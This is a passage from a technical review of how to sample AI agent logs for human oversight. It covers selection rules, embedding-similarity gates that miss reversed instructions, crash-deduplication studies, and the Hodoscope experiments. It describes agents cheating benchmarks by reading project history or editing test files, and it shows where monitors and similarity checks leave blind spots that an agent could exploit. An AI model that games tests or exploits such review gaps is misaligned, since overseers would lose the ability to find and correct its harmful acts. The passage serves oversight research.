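If farthest-point sampling starts from a fixed item and chooses 100 of 6,390 runs, the other 6,290 have no chance of review. Changing one of them in a way that does not affect its representation, such as altering a file path that the summary omits, does not change which runs are chosen, however serious the change. Choosing the starting item at random would guarantee each run only a 1 in 6,390 chance of review. Uniform sampling gives every run a chance of n/N, here about 1.6%, whatever it contains.

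No rule that selects n of N items can guarantee every item more than an n/N chance of review, because the inclusion probabilities add up to n. Only a rule that gives every item the same chance reaches that limit. This argument concerns the worst case. A 1.6% chance is little protection against a single act, and a diversity rule may find harm much sooner if the harm looks unusual under the metric. The argument holds even if no agent is trying to hide, although an agent that knew the rule could exploit it.

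The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK standard on audit sampling, similarly requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection, though they may favour larger sums. A sample from one part of the accounts supports conclusions only about that part. In the standard's example, an auditor samples only from the 20% of items that make up 90% of the value. The auditor can test the remaining 10% of the value separately or may consider it immaterial. With AI agents, ignoring the unread runs is harder to justify, because a single one could contain most of the harm.

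### Tests of the bound

Equilbey examined what the core-set bound requires and whether a smaller radius goes with a better selection. The proof requires zero loss at a labelled item for every label the item could have had, not only the one it received. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and a classifier sees one label and predicts it everywhere. Its training loss is zero, and neither its predictions nor the label probabilities change with distance, so the bound is close to zero for a large pool. Yet the classifier is wrong on about half the pool. Logs that omit an action's consequences create the same difficulty, since the same log could come from a harmless run or a harmful one.

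The proof holds for any measure of distance and for any selection made without access to the unseen labels, including a random selection. The bound therefore supports farthest-point sampling only if a smaller radius means a better selection.

Equilbey also worked out how small the radius r must be for the bound to be informative. The loss can't exceed L, so the bound must be below L. Suppose every item has one definite label, and let Δ be the smallest distance between two items with different labels. A class probability changes from 1 to 0 over that distance, so λ_class is at least 1/Δ, and the bound can be below L only if r is less than Δ/C. For the leak, with the two classes "harmful" and "harmless", r must be below 0.0025. A tighter proof removes the factor C but still requires r to be less than Δ. At that radius, every item has the same label as its nearest labelled neighbour, so copying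 the neighbour's label would already make no mistakes.

Equilbey then measured these distances on three pools:

- 600 points in a plane from two overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes, where even the best possible classifier makes 15% errors
- 1,297 small images of handwritten digits, called "digits" below
- 2,000 larger images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, compared under eight distances

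Four of the MNIST distances used no labels, and the other four came from networks trained on 100 to 20,000 separate labelled images. Each trial started with 20 random labels and added 8 to 128 more by uniform sampling, farthest-point sampling or *k-medoids*, which repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the average distance from each pool item to its nearest labelled item. Equilbey trained a simple classifier on each selection and repeated the trials 50 times.

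The table gives the share of each image pool that the two rules had to label before the radius, or the average distance, fell below Δ.

| Pool and distance | Farthest-point sampling, radius below Δ | k-medoids, average distance below Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels | 53.9% | 6.9% |
| MNIST, pixels | 89.5% | 27.8% |
| MNIST, cosine distance | 88.8% | 20.8% |
| MNIST, 50 principal components | 88.5% | 28.9% |
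| MNIST, random features | 93.3% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, features from 100 labels | 87.8% | 28.1% |
| MNIST, features from 1,000 labels | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| MNIST, features from 5,000 labels | 87.7% | 27.8% |
| MNIST, features from 20,000 labels | 88.0% | 27.7% |

The original bound needs an even smaller radius, Δ/C. For digits this is 0.12, but the two closest images are 0.33 apart, so only labelling the whole pool would be enough. The same was true of MNIST under all eight distances. No bound computable without the pool's labels was informative in any trial on the image pools. On the Gaussian pool, the radius became small enough, but the classes overlap, so the zero-loss condition could not hold.

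Equilbey tested whether a bound too loose to use as a guarantee could still rank selections correctly, and found that it did not do so consistently. The test compared pairs of selections to see whether the one with the smaller radius also had the smaller gap between its loss on the pool and its loss on the labelled items. It did on digits at the larger budgets, but on the Gaussian pool and on MNIST pixels, the selection with the smaller radius more often had the larger gap. The gap is an imperfect target, because some of the differences came from the loss on the labelled items while the loss on the pool barely changed. But the radius did not consistently rank selections by their error on new data either.

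Farthest-point sampling achieved the smallest radius, as intended. On MNIST, however, the average image was farther from its nearest labelled neighbour than under random choice, because farthest-point sampling used labels on isolated images. It was also less accurate than random choice under the four distances that used no labels. When Equilbey retrained a network after each batch and used it to measure distance, farthest-point sampling beat random choice on both image pools.

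The k-medoids rule beat random choice on both image pools under every distance. On digits with the retrained network and 148 labels, it lowered the error rate by 3.1 percentage points compared with random choice, while farthest-point sampling lowered it by 2.5. On the Gaussian pool it made little difference. Sener and Savarese had found a clustering method of this kind ineffective, and thought it failed to sample the tails of the data. They used thousands of labels and larger networks, so the two results may not conflict.

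Covering the pool well on average is a poor way to look for rare harm. Suppose one harmful run is at distance 1 from everything already chosen, while choosing one more routine run would bring each of 500 similar runs 0.01 closer to a chosen one. Choosing the harmful run reduces the total distance by 1 and choosing the routine run reduces it by 5, so k-medoids picks the routine run. Equilbey's accuracy scores count every image equally, which doesn't match the aim of a reviewer looking for a single disastrous act.

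### Likeness depends on which features count

A different metric could place the leak far from the routine run, but it would have to give some differences more weight than others. The *ugly duckling theorem* of the physicist Satosi Watanabe shows that any two distinct objects are equally similar if all properties count equally. Suppose that every possible subset of a collection of N objects is a property, and that similarity is the number of properties two objects share. A subset that contains both x and y can include or exclude each of the other N − 2 objects. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) explains that any two distinct objects therefore share 2^(N−2) properties.

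If similarity is the number of properties two runs share, and every set of runs counts as a property, then the leak is as similar to a routine run as a harmless rewording of that run is. Among these three runs, the routine run and the rewording share two properties, because both belong to the set of just those two runs and to the set of all three. The routine run and the leak also share two, for the same reason.

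Some pairs of items are more alike than others only when some properties count for more. Imafuku produces such differences by giving more weight to properties that a short computer program can describe, but those properties need not be related to harm. The metrics used in review also weight properties, based on edit counts or on the text that trained an embedding model.

Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", makes a related point using airport luggage. A spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman went too far in concluding that similarity was of little use in philosophy or science, since psychologists have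 built precise models of it in which the weights given to features change with the context, but in a review system someone still has to supply those weights.

*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treated the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's "grue" puzzle as cases of one general theorem. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue". Similarly, 100 harmless reviewed runs fit both "all runs are harmless" and "all runs are harmless except the unread ones". If the 100 runs were a random sample, the second description becomes less plausible, because chance would rarely pick only harmless runs from a pool with many harmful ones. If the runs were selected by similarity, ruling out the second description requires a further assumption about how the unread runs relate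 to the reviewed ones.

### Metrics learned from harm labels

Developers could try to learn the weights from examples that reviewers have labelled as harmful or harmless. Training would increase the distance between the two kinds, which lowers λ for harms like those in the examples. A metric trained on leaks might give more weight to the destination of a copied file, and it might then also separate runs that email customer records to a stranger from harmless ones.

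Equilbey's results suggest that such a metric improves typical cases more than the worst case. With 148 MNIST labels chosen by farthest-point sampling, 30% of the images had a nearest labelled neighbour of a different class when distance was measured on pixels, compared with 17% when it was measured on features learned from 20,000 labels. Yet to bring the radius below Δ, farthest-point sampling still had to label 88.0% of the pool, down from 89.5%. Δ depends on the closest pair of images with different labels, so one confusing pair is enough to keep it small. These results come from digit recognition, where a single overlooked pair matters less than it does in oversight.

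Learning the metric from labels also cannot recover information that the representation has lost, such as file paths left out of summaries, however many labels developers collect. Labels for leaks don't train the metric to separate "back up, delete" from "delete, back up". If all the labelled examples with reordered steps were harmless, training could even make the metric insensitive to order.

The labels come from runs that somebody has read, so if the old metric kept a kind of harm away from reviewers, the new metric will be trained without examples of it. Adding runs drawn uniformly at random to each batch gives such harm a chance to enter the training data, but that chance is small if the harm is rare.

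## Tests of similarity metrics on cases with known answers

Researchers test how an embedding model treats a reversed instruction by using pairs of texts whose relation they already know. The test closest to agent oversight is in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of *similarity gates*, which are checks in agent systems that embed two texts and compare their cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. Some gates drop documents as redundant, and others reuse a stored answer for a new question. Frias most closely studied a "drift guard" in a working agent system, which compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60.

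### Reversed instructions

Frias reports most results as *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of texts that agree gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair that disagree, with ties counting as half. A perfect metric scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a metric that almost always ranks the disagreeing pair higher scores near 0.

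In the first tests, the similarity scores mostly ranked pairs in the wrong order. On a set of 8 agreeing and 8 disagreeing pairs, the AUROC was 0.000, meaning the disagreeing pair had the higher similarity in all 64 possible comparisons. A test set for the drift guard contained 30 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning and 10 that kept it. The AUROC on that set was 0.267, or about 80 correct comparisons out of 300.

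But these test sets could not show whether the embeddings contained any information about meaning, because a metric that only counted shared words would also have scored near zero. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and they often restate one in entirely new words. In Frias's material, reversals had a Jaccard similarity (a measure of shared words) of about 0.715 with the original text, while full restatements had about 0.062.

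Frias built a set of pairs, divided into four cells, to separate wording from meaning. The table illustrates the design with invented variants of "Copy the customer records to the company archive."

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Copy the client records to the company archive." | "Back up our buyer list in the firm's own storage." |
| Opposite decision | "Do not copy the customer records to the company archive." | "Keep our buyer list out of the firm's own storage." |

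The set has 10 original texts for each of two tasks and a variant of each text in each of four cells, which makes 80 pairs. Frias matched the word overlap of the same-decision and opposite-decision variants, then calculated AUROC within each column, where word overlap no longer distinguished the two kinds of variant. The audit covered nine configurations of seven embedding models.

Comparing only the top-right and bottom-left cells, which is how people naturally write such pairs, again gave an AUROC of 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never more than 0.040. Within the columns, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. The drift guard's configuration was at chance, with 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. The two strongest models distinguished reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap at an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. All nine configurations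 were far better at distinguishing high overlap from low overlap, scoring at least 0.975.

The balanced test more fairly measures what an embedding model can represent. But the unbalanced test may be the better guide for a review system, because a harmful run can be closer to a routine run than a harmless rewording of the routine run is, as in the earlier calculations.

The drift guard itself caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the similarity was 0.9608. None of the 56 scored below 0.832, so the alarm threshold of 0.60 was out of reach. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored in the same range. Even the best threshold, chosen with the test answers in hand, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed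 rewrites that a gate catches and the share of faithful ones that it lets through, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The guard did worse on two other kinds of change than on negation. Its AUROC was about 0.44 for negations, but at most 0.125 when "must" became "should" and at most 0.160 when a quantity or unit changed. In an agent's log, a changed quantity could be the size of a payment.

Frias also tested a redundancy filter, which removes near-duplicate documents, from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. When a document disagreed with the original, the filter dropped that document 20% to 90% of the time at its default threshold of 0.95. Frias checked the test suites of four such components and found no test in which two texts share their wording but state different decisions.

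The audit is small, with 10 pairs per task in each cell. One language model wrote the pairs, mostly as short instructions about software or clinical work, and one annotator labelled them. The scores for individual models are therefore rough, and the result of 0 out of 56 applies to only one guard. The effect of word overlap is better supported because it appeared with every configuration.

### Negation in ordinary sentences

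*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations. One long sentence states that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98. The reversal may score higher simply because it adds one word and the harmless edit adds two. Even so, reversing the meaning did not lower the similarity below that of the harmless edit.

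In the same study, Kersting and colleagues had a language model rewrite the second of two neighbouring sentences, either lightly or in a way that contradicted or distorted the original. They compared several methods of detecting the distortions, all of which could leave hard cases undecided. Cosine similarity between whole sentence pairs missed 25% of the distorted cases it classified. Methods that used only the change from the first sentence's vector to the second's missed about 1% to 7%. The first sentence was always unchanged, so embedding both together probably diluted the difference, and a whole trajectory contains far more unchanged text.

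Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how ten embedding models score negated sentences. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a tool to negate the first sentence in each pair. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one model gave a similarity of 0.82 to a sentence that people considered almost equivalent and 0.94 to the negation. None of the nine models in that example rated the paraphrase as more similar than the negation.

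Across all pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the eight newer models in the study placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases on average. The negation was closer or tied in the other 23% or so. For pairs rated as only roughly similar, the negation was closer 51.57% of the time. Those cases are harder to call errors, since the paired sentences could differ in important details anyway.

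Cao's comparison has the flaw that Frias identified, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all of the original's words and a paraphrase does not. A harder test partly avoids this flaw by mixing negations with antonyms, so that "not bad" can match "good". The model has to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would score 33%. The results show that negation blindness depends heavily on the model. Two older models scored about 33%, the eight newer ones averaged 59%, and the best, with 7 billion parameters, reached 82%.

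### Lost in the comparison

A poor score can mean that the vector doesn't encode the negation, or that it does but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations for CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space so that people can use text to search for images.

One test ranked images by their CLIP similarity to captions such as "a dog" and "no dog". The two rankings should be opposites, but their correlation was 0.94. CLIP was good at recognising whether an object was present, with an AUROC of 0.88. But for "no dog", images without a dog outscored images with one only 11.2% of the time.

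Yet the captions' vectors did contain the negation. The step from the vector for an object to the vector for "not" that object pointed in a similar direction for different objects, and this direction alone ranked images correctly more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.70. To see why it had so little effect, Alshehri and colleagues split a caption's vector t into two parts:

t = t_concepts + t_rest

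The first part is the combination of the plain object vectors that comes closest to t. The second is what remains, including any trace of "no", "and" or "or". An image with vector v then gets the score

v · t = v · t_concepts + v · t_rest

The first term varies much more between images than the second, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the objects in the caption and very little on its logic. When Alshehri and colleagues multiplied the second term by increasing factors, the AUROC for negation rose from 12% to about 66%. This did not work for "neither A nor B", because the second term pointed in the wrong direction.

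A simpler fix, which estimates the probability p that the object is present and scores its absence as 1 − p, worked better. It raised the AUROC to 88.7% without retraining the model. A review system could similarly give every run a separate score for "sends data outside the company", but somebody has to name that concept first. The experiments covered only simple logic about one or two objects in pictures, and comparisons between two texts may behave differently. Still, the results are consistent with Frias's finding that some models can separate a reversal from a paraphrase even though no fixed threshold on their similarity works well.

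### Repairs and their price

If the vector already contains the missing information, the smallest fix is to change how vectors are compared, without changing the model. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated negations from paraphrases. This raised the newer models' average accuracy from 77.25% to 81.93% and lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point out of 100. On the harder test with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised accuracy from 59% to 74%.

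Retraining the model brings larger gains but has greater drawbacks. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained a model to move sentences away from their negations and towards hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". They tested it on NevIR, a benchmark where each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and the model must rank the documents correctly for both queries.

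Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, also trained models on swapped word roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". They argue on theoretical grounds that a single vector that must keep texts on the same topic close together has little room to separate such sentences. All four models they trained became worse at general search, measured by how near the top of the results relevant documents appear. The training clearly lowered the similarity of negated sentences and sentences with reversed spatial relations, but it separated swapped roles less reliably.

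| Repair | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the vector (Cao) | Paraphrase closer than negation: 77.3% to 81.9% of cases | Correlation with human ratings: 86.6 to 85.7 |
| Training on negation and hedging (Truong and colleagues) | NevIR: 8.1% to 40.6%, where chance is 25% | Search score: 43.1 to 35.8; clustering score: 43.7 to 36.9 |
| Training on negation, word roles and spatial relations, three small models (Ralev and colleagues) | Uneven, weakest for word roles | Search score down 8% to 9% |
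| The same training, one larger model (Ralev and colleagues) | Not reported separately | Search score down 40% |

The lower clustering score matters for review because many selection rules rely on grouping similar runs. Reducing merging could also increase crowding out.

Another approach is to use the embedding for a rough first comparison and a second model to check the matched pairs. Ralev and colleagues trained a small network that reads a grid of similarities between the individual tokens of two texts, and it separated altered sentences from true matches much better than the single vectors did. A common shortcut, which adds up the scores of the best match for each token, improved search results but still rated the altered sentences as almost identical. Truong and colleagues had a general language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compare NevIR's documents directly, and it scored 74% without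 special training. Further training on their negation data raised this to 78% but lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 75% to 67%.

Near-duplicate removal is well suited to a second check by a language model. The 6,390 runs in the hacking study form about 20 million pairs, too many for the model to read cheaply, but it could read only the pairs that the embedding flags as duplicates before the software deletes anything. This would reduce merging but not crowding out.

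Any such check needs to be tested on texts written by someone other than its developers. Frias tried a gate that used both word overlap and cosine similarity, and predicted that it would pass. It scored 0.750 on the project's existing rewrites but 0.533, close to chance, on rewrites from a separate session that had not been given the project's texts or code. The score of an off-the-shelf model for detecting contradictions also fell, from 0.831 to 0.533. Word overlap between the faithful rewrites and their originals ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a rule based on the first set did not work on the second.

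### Stack hashes and real bugs

Tests of hashing can use a firmer standard of truth, because developers can check whether fixing one bug stops both crashes in a pair. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to make it crash. A few bugs can produce tens of thousands of crashes, so developers group the crashes and examine one from each group. They often group them by *stack trace*, a list of the function calls in progress when the program crashed. *Stack hashing* turns the most recent few calls, often three to five, into a short code and treats crashes with the same code as the same bug. It checks only whether the codes match, whereas MinHash and SimHash measure how close two items are.

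In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) checked this method on the program cxxfilt. They built 812 successive versions of the program, ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each, and recorded which bug fix stopped which crash. They traced nearly all the inputs to nine bugs.

Hashing the three most recent calls produced 595 codes for those nine bugs, 362 of them for a single bug. A developer who examined one crash per code could therefore spend about 60% of the effort on that one bug, which is an example of crowding out. Merging also occurred, since about 16% of the codes covered crashes from more than one bug. The rarest bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their codes with other bugs. Klees and colleagues conclude that stack hashing would have discarded that bug.

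Whether the bug would have been a blind spot depends on how many crashes shared its codes. A random sample of 595 inputs would have had only about a 2% chance of including either of its two crashes. Picking one crash at random per code does worse than random sampling only if the two shared groups contain more than about 100 crashes each. Always keeping the first crash in each group could miss the bug every time.

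Including more calls in the hash makes it less likely to merge different bugs but more likely to split one bug into several. Klees and colleagues describe a function that corrupts a piece of text and makes the program crash two calls later. If the hash covers only the last two calls, a crash caused by a different function that corrupts the text in the same way gets the same code, so the two bugs are counted as one. If the hash covers five calls, the first bug gets two codes because two parts of the program can trigger it.

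### Embeddings for crashes

Later work replaced exact matching with embeddings. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. It embedded each crash's stack trace together with a report from a memory-error detector, then clustered the vectors.

*Purity* is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so it falls when a method merges different bugs. *Inverse purity* is the share of crashes that are in the group containing the most crashes from their bug, so it falls when a method splits a bug across many groups. Hashing the whole stack trace gave an average purity of 98% and an inverse purity of 69%. Embeddings also gave a purity of 98%, but raised inverse purity to 94%.

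Embeddings improved on hashing almost entirely by splitting each bug across fewer groups. The average bug was spread over 24.9 unnecessary extra groups with hashing and only 0.8 with embeddings. It shared a group with an average of 0.5 other bugs with hashing and 0.7 with embeddings. Developers using embeddings would therefore have far fewer duplicates to read, with about the same risk of missing a bug or a slightly higher one.

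Rare bugs also have very little effect on purity, because it weights every crash equally. In the cxxfilt data, merging the rarest bug completely into another group would lower purity by 2/57,142, or less than 0.004 percentage points.

The most difficult program was xmllint, whose crashes follow long paths through the code that differ only slightly between bugs. Hashing split the crashes from its eight bugs into 825 groups. The main embedding model produced 22 groups with a purity of 83%, while two other models put every crash into a single group. Agent trajectories can also be long and nearly identical, so the choice of embedding model may matter as much for them.

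When several groupings looked about equally good, Herter and colleagues chose the one with the fewest groups. They reasoned that a bug hidden by a coarse grouping will probably turn up again after developers fix the others. That is sensible for fuzzing, where developers can keep running the program, but an agent that has published customer records has already done the damage and may never produce a second log for reviewers to find.

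Newer fuzzing research still reports different bugs being merged. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a set of tests for fuzzers that target device firmware, describes two bugs that overflow different areas of memory but corrupt the same variable. Grouping rules can treat the resulting crashes as one bug, so developers miss a vulnerability.

### Edit distance

Crash reports also provide the closest comparable test of edit distance. Researchers have used string matching on them since the mid-2000s (*S3M*, 2021). *K-Detector* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used 5,604 pairs of duplicate crashes and 5,604 pairs of different ones from the records of SAP HANA, a large commercial database. The company's previous method, edit distance between characters, did worse than counting how many of the most recent function calls matched. K-Detector's new method beat both, with an AUROC of 0.986.

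The new method still used edit distance, but only to compare function names within matching parts of the database. It first mapped each function name to the part it belongs to, and it gave more weight to the most recent calls. *TraceSim* (Vasiliev, Koznov and colleagues, 2020) also beat earlier methods on manually labelled reports by combining edit distance with learned weights. In both cases, knowledge about which differences matter improved the metric. Without it, edit distance can confuse unrelated functions with similar names, such as Herter and colleagues' example of "beginPass" and "beginParse", which are only two edits apart.

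Embedding methods have since outperformed these. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) describes a language model, adapted to stack traces, that beat Vasiliev and colleagues' metric by more than 20% in AUROC on one of the paper's datasets.

No one appears to have published a test of edit distance like Frias's test of embeddings, which used reversed and faithful instructions with matched wording. The result is fairly predictable, however, because standard edit distance counts edits without regard to meaning.

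### From pairs to whole trajectories

Most of the embedding tests use texts of one or two sentences. A model that separates "withhold" from "administer" in a short instruction may not separate them when the word appears once in a 2,000-token log, and averaging step vectors would shrink the difference further. The sentence tests therefore probably overstate how sensitive embeddings would be on whole runs.

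Pair tests can also make embeddings look worse than they would be in practice. Frias changed as little as possible between a text and its reversal, but a real agent that leaks data may also search for credentials, run into errors or explain itself in unusual language. Any of these could make its trajectory less similar to routine ones, even if the metric gave the harmful command almost no weight.

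A reviewer can miss a harmful run even when the metric has a good AUROC. Suppose a metric ranks runs by how far they are from routine work, and its AUROC for harmful against harmless runs is 0.90. If one of 6,390 runs is harmful, on average about 640 harmless runs will rank ahead of it, and a reviewer who reads the top 100 will probably miss it. The harmful run could also rank first, because AUROC averages over the whole list and doesn't measure how often harmful runs land in the top 100.

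Pair tests also leave out the rest of the pool, which affects what a selection rule picks. The rule could pick both logs in a pair for review from one pool and neither from another, even though their similarity to each other is the same.

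## Experiments on AI agents' logs

Whether a selection rule shows misbehaviour to a reviewer depends on the whole pool of logs, so the most useful tests use real pools in which researchers know where the misbehaviour is. Zhong and colleagues ran such a test on Hodoscope, their tool for reviewing agents' actions. They counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a known problem if the actions were ordered by Hodoscope, at random, or by farthest-point sampling.

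### How Hodoscope orders actions

Hodoscope, the tool described earlier, summarises each action (a tool call and its result), embeds the summary, places it on a two-dimensional map and compares how densely different groups of runs fill each region. It makes the map with t-SNE, a projection method designed to keep close neighbours together. Before making the map, Hodoscope copies actions from the smaller groups so that the largest group does not dominate the layout. It discards the copies afterwards.

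To build a reading list, the software picks actions one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest score. For action i of group g, the score is:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) · min ‖x_i − x_j‖, over all actions j already picked

Here Δ_g(x_i) is the density difference from the earlier formula, the group's density at x_i minus the average density of the other groups. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already picked. The weight w ranges from 0.1 to 1 where the group is denser than the others, and from 0 to 0.1 where it is sparser. An action in a sparser place must therefore be at least ten times as far from the nearest picked action as one with full weight to be chosen for review ahead of it.

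Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At that rate, processing the almost 1.3 million steps in the earlier example of 6,390 hacking runs would cost about $3,800.

### Rank to first hit on three test sets

Zhong and colleagues used three sets of coding runs:

- *Commit0* asks agents to rewrite code that its creators removed from software projects. The creators had left each project's history in place, so an agent could look up the original with a command such as "git log". The test compared the model MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 others.
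- *ImpossibleBench* contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The test compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the solvable originals.
- *iQuest/SWE-bench* contains runs of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 on real software bugs. An outdated setup exposed the later fixes in the project history. The comparison group was four other models.

An action counted as confirmed misbehaviour if it matched strict text rules for reading the project history (on Commit0 and iQuest/SWE-bench) or editing a test file (on ImpossibleBench). Each of ten trials used a random half of every group's actions. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the rank to first hit over the trials.

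| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest/SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Density and distance, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Distance alone | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Full method without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Full method with weaker models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| Outlier ranking with HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
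| Uniform random | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |
| *Share of actions that are misbehaviour* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

The full method reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on every set, 6 to 23 times sooner than random order.

Distance alone, which is plain farthest-point sampling on the map, did worse on average than random order on all three sets, although Zhong and colleagues write that it was worse on two. It also put fewer confirmed problems among the first 20 actions, with 1.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on the three sets against 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 for random order. The agreement between the three sets is more persuasive than any one result, because no single difference is large compared with its uncertainty. On iQuest/SWE-bench, for example, the gap is 11 places, and a standard deviation of 30 over ten trials gives a standard error of about 9.

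The small spreads for random order are misleading because they apparently describe averages over the 100 times Zhong and colleagues shuffled the actions in each trial. A reviewer who read the ImpossibleBench actions in one random order could easily find the first problem at rank 10 or rank 200.

### Why spreading out hurt

Farthest-point sampling picks about the same number of actions from each region of the map, however many actions the region holds. Suppose a map has 100 equal cells, and cheating fills one cell that holds 17% of all the actions. A reviewer who reads actions in random order reaches that cell after about six actions on average. A reviewer who reads one action from every cell before returning to any reaches it after about 50. Real farthest-point sampling also tends to start with isolated actions at the edges of the map, and many of those are harmless oddities, which cause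 the crowding out described earlier.

Cheating agents often repeat themselves, so their actions sit close together. On Commit0, 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions exploited the project history. Favouring crowded regions was enough to put one of these at rank 1, even without comparing groups, and it was nearly enough on iQuest/SWE-bench. On ImpossibleBench, where misbehaviour was rarest, comparing groups cut the average rank from 62 to 4.

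The result would probably reverse for a single harmful act. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and has a cell of the map to itself, random order reaches it after about 5,000 actions, while the one-per-cell rule still needs about 50. None of the three sets tests this, because even the rarest misbehaviour in them accounted for 132 actions. The experiment is therefore evidence against using distance to find repeated misbehaviour, but it provides little evidence about finding isolated acts. A rule that favours crowded parts of the map would delay their review.

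Zhong and colleagues also measured distance on the two-dimensional t-SNE map, which preserves close neighbourhoods better than long distances. Farthest-point sampling might therefore do better or worse with the original 3,072-dimensional vectors.

### Removing the summaries and ranking outliers

When Zhong and colleagues embedded the raw text of actions instead of summaries, the average rank on iQuest/SWE-bench worsened from 3 to 31, about the same as random order. They suggest that names from particular projects and tools dominated the comparison. Swapping the summariser and the embedding model for weaker ones from 2024 made little difference on any set. Stripping out project details therefore seems to have mattered more than the quality of the models.

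Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense clusters, to rank outliers. They fitted clusters to the comparison groups, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They used the known answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each set (128, 256 and 2). Even so, the method took three times as long as random order on iQuest/SWE-bench. It does not distinguish an action that is odd on its own from one that belongs to a pattern found only in the target group, so isolated odd actions can fill the top of the list.

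### Limits of the ranks

Hodoscope uncovered a flaw in Commit0 that nobody had reported before. Its map showed a cluster of history commands that was distinctive to MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, each of the smaller drops amounts to two tasks and could partly be chance. Each discovery in the study took the researchers less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions in the interactive map.

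The ranks are weaker evidence about what the tool misses. The answer key for Commit0 lists a kind of misbehaviour that Hodoscope had found, so it could not include a kind that Hodoscope overlooked. ImpossibleBench is a fairer test because its creators designed the tasks to provoke cheating. But its key counted only edits to test files, not other cheats such as special-case code that detects a test.

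Zhong and colleagues also measured ranks only within the group they knew to misbehave. A reviewer of Commit0 who didn't suspect any particular model would have 15 reading lists, one per model, and might read the first item on most of them before reaching MiniMax-M2.5's.

Relying on the rank also assumes that reviewers recognise a problem when they see it. Zhong and colleagues showed one of the "git log" actions to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the cheat only after they described the exploit. A human reviewer could make the same mistake.

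Examples of past cheating do not always help an automated judge. Adding six examples from Hodoscope to the judge's instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on ImpossibleBench from 0.619 to 0.684, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86% without the examples. The examples may have led it to focus on familiar cheats and overlook others.

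Hodoscope needs at least two groups of runs to compare, and someone has to choose them well. Without a comparison group, it falls back on density and distance, which required reviewing 62 actions on ImpossibleBench. If all 15 models on Commit0 had read the project history equally often, the density difference for that behavior would have been about zero and the weight about 0.1.

### Harm that lies in the target

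In all three test sets, the kind of action reveals the misbehaviour. A summary can show that an agent browsed the project history or edited a test file without naming the project or the file. Other harms depend on the target, such as which folder an agent deletes or where it sends a file.

In an example from Hodoscope's instructions to the summariser, an agent tries to move a file into a folder called "deployment", and the recommended summary describes this as moving the file into a "target directory". If "deployment" were a public web folder, that summary would leave out that the agent was trying to publish the file, not just store it. Zhong and colleagues refined the instructions on 19 ordinary coding actions, none of which involved misbehaviour.

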